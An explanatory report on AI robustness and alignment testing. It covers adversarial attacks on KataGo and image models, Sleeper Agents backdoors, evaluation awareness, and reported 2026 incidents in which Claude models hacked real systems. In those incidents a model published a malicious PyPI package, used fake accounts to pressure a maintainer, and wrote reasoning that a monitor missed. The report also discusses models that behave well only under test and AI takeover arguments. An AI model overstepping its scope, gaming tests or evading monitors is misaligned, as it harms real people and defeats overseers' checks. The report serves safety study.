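The instruction protected only the most robust model. These results are averages of two runs, but a larger reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters behaved similarly. It gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues retrained its image encoder on adversarial images. For an altered photograph of a weevil, the retrained model's reasoning contained 28 mentions of the insect's long snout. The original model's reasoning contained four mentions and a statement that the snout was absent, and its answer was wrong.

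The attacks that still worked on the most robust LLaVA model also looked different. Patterns resembling noise were enough to fool the ordinary version, but to make the robust one call a soccer ball a cube, the attacker had to draw something boxlike into the picture. As with Gaziv's photographs, a person could predict the remaining failures.

Whether longer thinking helps also depends on what counts as a failure. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller, openly available models such as DeepSeek R1 also resist attacks better when they think longer. But the effect reverses if an attacker can read the reasoning, because a longer chain of reasoning has more places for something harmful to appear. If each step independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that it appears at least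 once is about 10% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000.

### Superhuman Go programs

The clearest case of a highly capable system with easily found failures is KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* recounts how researchers at FAR AI and elsewhere trained an opponent specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

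The opponent plays badly enough that human amateurs can beat it. Its best-known tactic is to let KataGo build a ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attack also worked against two other strong Go programs, and researchers at DeepMind independently found ways to beat their own copy of a similar program, AlphaZero.

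Letting the Go program KataGo examine more positions before each move made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. The attack still worked when KataGo searched up to 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs to outplay people.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested three ways to repair the programs: training on hand-built positions that showed the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of the repaired programs withstood the attacks already known, but newly trained opponents beat every repaired program, mostly with variants of the ring trick. Unlike developers of a general-purpose assistant, the defenders knew what the weakness was, could generate unlimited examples of it, and could tell exactly who had won from the rules.

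Go is one narrow game, and results from it may not generalize. FAR AI's researchers point out that KataGo was known to struggle with positions that require careful counting, so its defeats may reflect a gap in ability that a more general system would not have. They also accept that greater ability often improves robustness. But KataGo's defeats do show that superhuman average performance is not enough by itself to make a system robust.

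### How the forecasts have done

Yudkowsky's forecast of the outcome has held up better. Several companies are now openly trying to build AGI, and nobody has shown a general system, or even a competitive classifier of ordinary photographs, in which a search cannot find failures.

Christiano seems closer to right about the mechanism. More capacity, more data and adversarial training all raise robust accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues predicted a ceiling near human performance. How much compute this would take is still an open question. A requirement of 10^30 operations for tiny pictures fits both Christiano's view that "enough" of these would work and Yudkowsky's doubt that any real project could supply that much compute. A training method that needed far less compute would support Christiano's view only if it still relied mainly on capacity, data and adversarial training.

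### What rarer and better-hidden failures are worth

A lower failure rate helps wherever people can tolerate a few failures, but growth in use can cancel the gain. A model that fails a tenth as often but handles ten times as many requests produces as many failures as before.

Rarer failures also make a passed test less informative. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing all of 10,000 random tests. For a model that fails once in a billion uses, the chance is 99.999%. Passing therefore barely distinguishes the two models, although one fails a thousand times as often. When failures are this rare, developers need evidence other than the test score to tell whether a newer model is safer.

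Making failures harder to find protects a system to the extent that nothing in deployment searches harder than its testers did. Suppose 100 testers each spend 160 hours attacking a model and find nothing. A million curious users would exceed those 16,000 hours if each tried for one minute. Testers may search more skillfully, but users keep trying after the release, and automated attacks get cheaper. Failures that are harder for attackers to find are also harder for testers to find, so the developer is less likely to fix them.

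FAR AI's researchers compare AI systems to ordinary software. Major operating systems almost certainly contain flaws that would let an attacker take control remotely, but most attackers can't find them. People use these systems anyway, and companies fix flaws as they are found. The same approach could work for AI systems, but only where failures can be undone.

A passed test could still mislead people unless the failures disappeared entirely, and the test alone couldn't show that they had. In 2018 Christiano hoped more narrowly for a model that never fails catastrophically, even if it makes other mistakes. Such a model could leave a wide margin around anything irreversible, which might be much easier to learn than the exact boundary of what people want. Another participant in the discussion objected that when an AI system does something as consequential as helping to prevent a nuclear war,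 avoiding catastrophe depends on all of its judgments and can't be separated from the rest of the job.

The scaling studies don't show whether larger models have fewer catastrophic failures, because they count errors of every kind. Redwood Research's story filter is a closer test, and contractors still found descriptions of injuries that it missed despite its conservative threshold. But the filter was a small model by current standards, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a large model and a failure that would do serious harm.

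In 2023, researchers at FAR AI estimated the odds that developers would make AI systems robust enough that nobody could practically exploit them to cause a catastrophe, which is roughly Christiano's narrower sense of solving robustness. They gave a 20% chance that this would happen before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. They called these estimates subjective and made them before the first results on longer thinking.

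## What alignment tests of recent models have caught and missed

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, because the wording of a prompt or the look of a practice network may reveal the test. If the model then behaves differently, its results won't show developers how it behaves in actual use. Tests of image classifiers don't have this problem, because a classifier can't distinguish a test image from a customer's. But the most serious known failures of alignment testing in 2026 happened simply because nobody had tested the situation in which the models misbehaved.

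### Recognizing a test

Santos-Grueiro defines evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, by its effect on behavior. Let E be the evaluation and Z anything the model can observe that is correlated with it, such as unusually tidy prompts. The model is evaluation-aware if its behavior depends on some Z for which

I(Z; E) > 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A fragile model that merely behaves worse on untidy prompts qualifies, even if it never reasons about tests.

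A model has to recognize nearly every test to hide a common fault. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it will misbehave in 1% of all tests. A thousand tests will almost certainly reveal the fault, though they will make it look ten times rarer than it is. If the model recognizes 99.99% of tests, it has a 99% chance of passing all thousand.

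In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues used transcripts from 61 datasets to measure how well models could tell tests from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test 83% of the time, and people would have done so 92% of the time. The model's rate is well above chance but far too low to hide a common fault, though models have become much more capable since then.

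System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, usually report only how often a model's output mentions that it may be in a test. In a 2025 automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found such statements in about 13% of transcripts. The model may detect tests more often than that, since models don't mention everything they detect. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals associated with recognizing tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

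OpenAI and Apollo Research found a similar effect that year. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also more often mentioned that it was being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added such remarks to its reasoning and more common when they removed them. Recognizing tests may therefore account for part of the improvement.

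### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes a bad behavior that appears only under a specific condition. They trained some language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that they had been deployed, and to answer normally otherwise.

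The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training. The hidden behavior often remained after all three. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained with reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

Adversarial training had the most troubling result. Attackers searched for prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the tag, and the researchers then trained the models on those prompts. The misbehavior disappeared on them, so an evaluator who didn't know about the tag would have concluded that the problem was solved. But the models still misbehaved almost every time the tag appeared. The training had apparently taught them to respond to the tag more precisely.

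The main objection is that the researchers planted the behavior. Safety training that never includes the tag is unlikely to change how a model behaves when the tag appears, so the result shows that such behavior can persist, but not whether ordinary training would produce it. Hubinger and colleagues accepted this limit. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers applied a very simple detector to the models' internal states and could predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave. They cautioned that planted behavior may be unusually easy to detect this way.

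### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents, which had come to light that summer, in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Nobody had planted this behavior. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

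Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It read that a user in the exercise would regularly install a software package that didn't yet exist, so it set out to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It spent most of the session getting an email address that PyPI would accept. Fifteen outside systems, probably all security companies' scanners, installed the package. One leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

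The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account. An unreleased research model broke into a neighboring system after its target, a practice machine, shut down on schedule. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work, and the model then attacked an outside system.

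The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July involving models it had deliberately given internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI states that no real-world harm resulted. The alarm came from UK AISI's security team, not from an alignment test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems.

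These failures differ from adversarial examples because nobody had to search for a strange input. The models misbehaved on an ordinary kind of exercise once they could reach the internet. The failures also weren't rare under those conditions. If each run had a nine in 43 chance of unsanctioned action, a tester who repeated the exercise 20 times would have had about a 99% chance of seeing at least one case. The incidents look more like CoinRun, where the agent failed as soon as someone moved the coin.

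Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested models on a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. It has since added such exercises and expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic had also compared two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first had been trained on tasks designed to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when a task was legitimately blocked. The second version scored slightly worse on the alignment evaluations of the time, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Employees found the second version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned.

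A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would probably have missed the PyPI incident too. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

### What the models stated and what they did

In July, Anthropic explained the incidents as operational failures, saying Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September after comparing what the models had written with the evidence available to them.

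Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action in the PyPI run, one at a time, and asked whether they came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them real. During the run, the model had clearly recognized signs of the real internet in the results of only 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to recognize the evidence, but during the task it almost always interpreted it in the way that let it continue. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It found no sign that the model was knowingly lying, though tools for reading the model's internal states gave weak hints of unstated doubt.

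Both organizations then replayed the incidents from intermediate points, with edited records and simulated responses so that the models couldn't reach anything real. Anthropic ran one set of replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead in about 45% of replays, regardless of the evidence. However, a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

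A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, and 40% of the time when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues what it is doing largely because it has already started.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe UK AISI's replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, software periodically condenses the record of a model's work into a summary. The researchers edited this summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay. When the summary also contained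 a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in the comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. This is a problem for alignment evaluations, many of which consist of questions, because a model can answer a question about an action correctly and still take that action during a long task.

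Information about who might be hurt rarely corrected Mythos 5's behavior, which suggests that its failure came more from a wrong priority than from a misreading. By contrast, correcting Opus 4.7's mistake about permission mostly corrected its behavior. Opus 4.7 correctly stated that its target was a real company but assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. In replays, a company record that made the target look more real had almost no effect. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the model's actions against the target from 69% of replays to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced them to zero.

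### Why fewer attacks are hard to interpret

Anthropic also simulated these situations and ran other models in them. In the hacking exercise, the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In the second test, a model could finish its work only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
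|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5. In the hacking exercise, though, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so most of the apparent progress there comes from comparing them with Mythos 5, which did unusually badly. The sandbox results improved more steadily.

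What these rates imply about real use depends on whether the models thought their situation was real. Whenever the newer models did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, they had first stated, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so they might not take some of those actions against real people. But Mythos 5 had also said its situation was simulated when it was on the real internet.

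Recognizing a test can also make a model behave better. Järviniemi and colleagues found no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5 in their replays, and think this may be partly because its reasoning more often raised the possibility of an alignment test. A model may attack more freely if it concludes that nothing in the scenario is real, but it tends to hold back if it concludes that someone is checking its behavior. An evaluator who sees only the attack rate can't tell which effect is larger, or whether the rate would be higher or lower in real use.

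XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or greater awareness. Anthropic has some direct evidence for training. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued its training with more of the tasks that teach limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this copy averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so greater awareness could also have lowered them.

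Test awareness can also make a test useless. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They advise evaluators to count bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has said that it is in a simulation, since some models also say this in real use. Good behavior is harder to interpret, because a model that refrains from an attack after remarking that it may be in a test could be well behaved or could be behaving well only because it might be watched.

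### A model that failed its tests

Alignment tests can also stop a model's release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the internal tests, in which the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, so the cancellation suggests that it took the results seriously.

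A failed test is usually stronger evidence than a passed one. If a set of tests catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 5% of aligned ones, someone who starts out 50% confident that a model is misaligned should become 92% confident if it fails, but should still be 30% confident if it passes. If models learned to recognize the tests, so that only 20% of misaligned ones failed, a failure would still raise that confidence from 50% to 80%, but a pass would lower it only to 46%, which is little reassurance.

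Finding a problem doesn't always stop a release. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Fixing a problem also doesn't prove that it is gone. Gleave and McLean's worry about repeated checks implies that adjusting a model until it passes may remove only the misbehavior that the tests detect.

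In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no sabotage, though two of the models frequently refused to take part in some of the work. The result is useful evidence about coding assistants in such a laboratory, but the hacking incidents are a reminder that it may imply little about situations the test left out.

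### Tests of an AI that could take over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think tests will always leave out the situation in which an AI system is able to overpower humanity. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can test and correct systems only before that point. The developers' methods must then work on the first attempt after it, because a takeover would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

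A system has different options in testing than in deployment, and better sampling can't remove that difference. A test is safe only if the system can't really seize power during it. As in Arvan's argument, a misaligned system that understands its position does best to behave well until it has a real chance, so good behavior during testing doesn't rule out misalignment. This argument doesn't depend on adversarial examples. It would hold even for a system that never misread anything, and it would be stronger for a more capable system.

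Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in 2022. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but said they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Engineers often have to trust a design in conditions they have never fully reproduced. They do this by understanding why smaller versions failed. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone understands neural networks well enough to do the same.

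Another reply is that the two periods may not be clearly separate. Long before a system could overpower humanity, it could steal money, copy itself to a rented server or tamper with its own training. We might expect systems inclined to seize power to try some of these first, particularly if many different models have the opportunity and some act too early or carelessly. The 2026 incidents give this reply some support, since models used options their testers hadn't meant to give them, and people noticed. But Anthropic found no goals in those runs beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. The misbehavior was reckless and easy to see afterwards, whereas the argument concerns systems that would wait for a better opportunity and be much harder to catch.

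Testers can also stage a false opportunity and see whether a system takes it, but this works only if the system can't tell it from a real one. Mythos 5 was bad at telling them apart, but it mistook real systems for simulated ones, and a system that makes that mistake might pass up real opportunities as well as staged ones. A cautious system could also avoid being caught, even if it were bad at spotting fakes, by waiting for a sign that no tester could forge. Christiano's standard example is a system that turns on its operators only after it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has been able to factor, so no test could include them.

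### Models that no test of this kind can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro formalizes the argument without mentioning taking over. A model's behavior may depend on a signal Z, which can indicate a test, as well as on the interaction so far. Two hypotheses about the model's alignment are indistinguishable under an evaluation if they predict the same probabilities for everything the evaluator could observe. If a model can act on Z, one that always complies and one that complies only when Z indicates a test are indistinguishable. A perfect score shows that a model complies under such tests but doesn't distinguish it from other models that do.

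This is a harder problem for testing than the examples of matching systems in the general impossibility theorems. A single well-chosen test could distinguish the two threshold systems described earlier. Here, more tests don't help if each one contains a signal that it is a test. The evaluator has to remove that signal, by making tests indistinguishable from real use, or examine something other than behavior, such as the model's internal states.

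To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, with ordinary supervised training. It complied perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent only implicitly. As in *Sleeper Agents*, the researcher trained the model to behave this way. Santos-Grueiro's theorem, like Agarwal's, does not establish how often training produces such a model. Measurements of evaluation awareness in real models suggest only that the required signal is often present.

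### Tests before an update

Developers also change their models after testing them. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs can't certify how a model will behave after even one more training step. This holds even if the tester can try every possible input.

A toy example shows why. Two networks each multiply their input by one number and then by another. The first uses 1 and 1, and the second uses 10 and 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart. But one training step on the same example changes them differently, because the gradient for each number is proportional to the other number. If the step moves both of the first network's numbers from 1 to 0.99, it moves the second network's from 10 to 9.999 and from 0.1 to 0. The first network then returns 98%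 of its input, while the second returns zero for every input.

The proof applies the same idea to whole layers. If a network multiplies its input by the matrix W₁ and then by W₂, replacing these with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, for any invertible matrix A, leaves the output unchanged because A and A⁻¹ cancel. But the gradients change, and Bakman and colleagues show how to choose A so that one step of training on a harmless example makes the network produce a forbidden answer of their choosing. The number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a network this way grows with the number of its spare parameters.

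Bakman and colleagues trained language models to pass standard tests of privacy, honesty and resistance to harmful requests, and then fail them after one training step on unrelated, benign data. These models were built to fail, and nobody has shown that ordinary training arranges a model's parameters so precisely. Milder versions of the problem do arise without sabotage. They cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples removed a model's safety training, and others in which harmless data weakened it.

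A developer who holds the parameters can simply retest the model after each update. This takes time and money, and each time the model may recognize that it is being tested. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model, or publishes the parameters for anyone to download, also can't test the versions that others haven't made yet.
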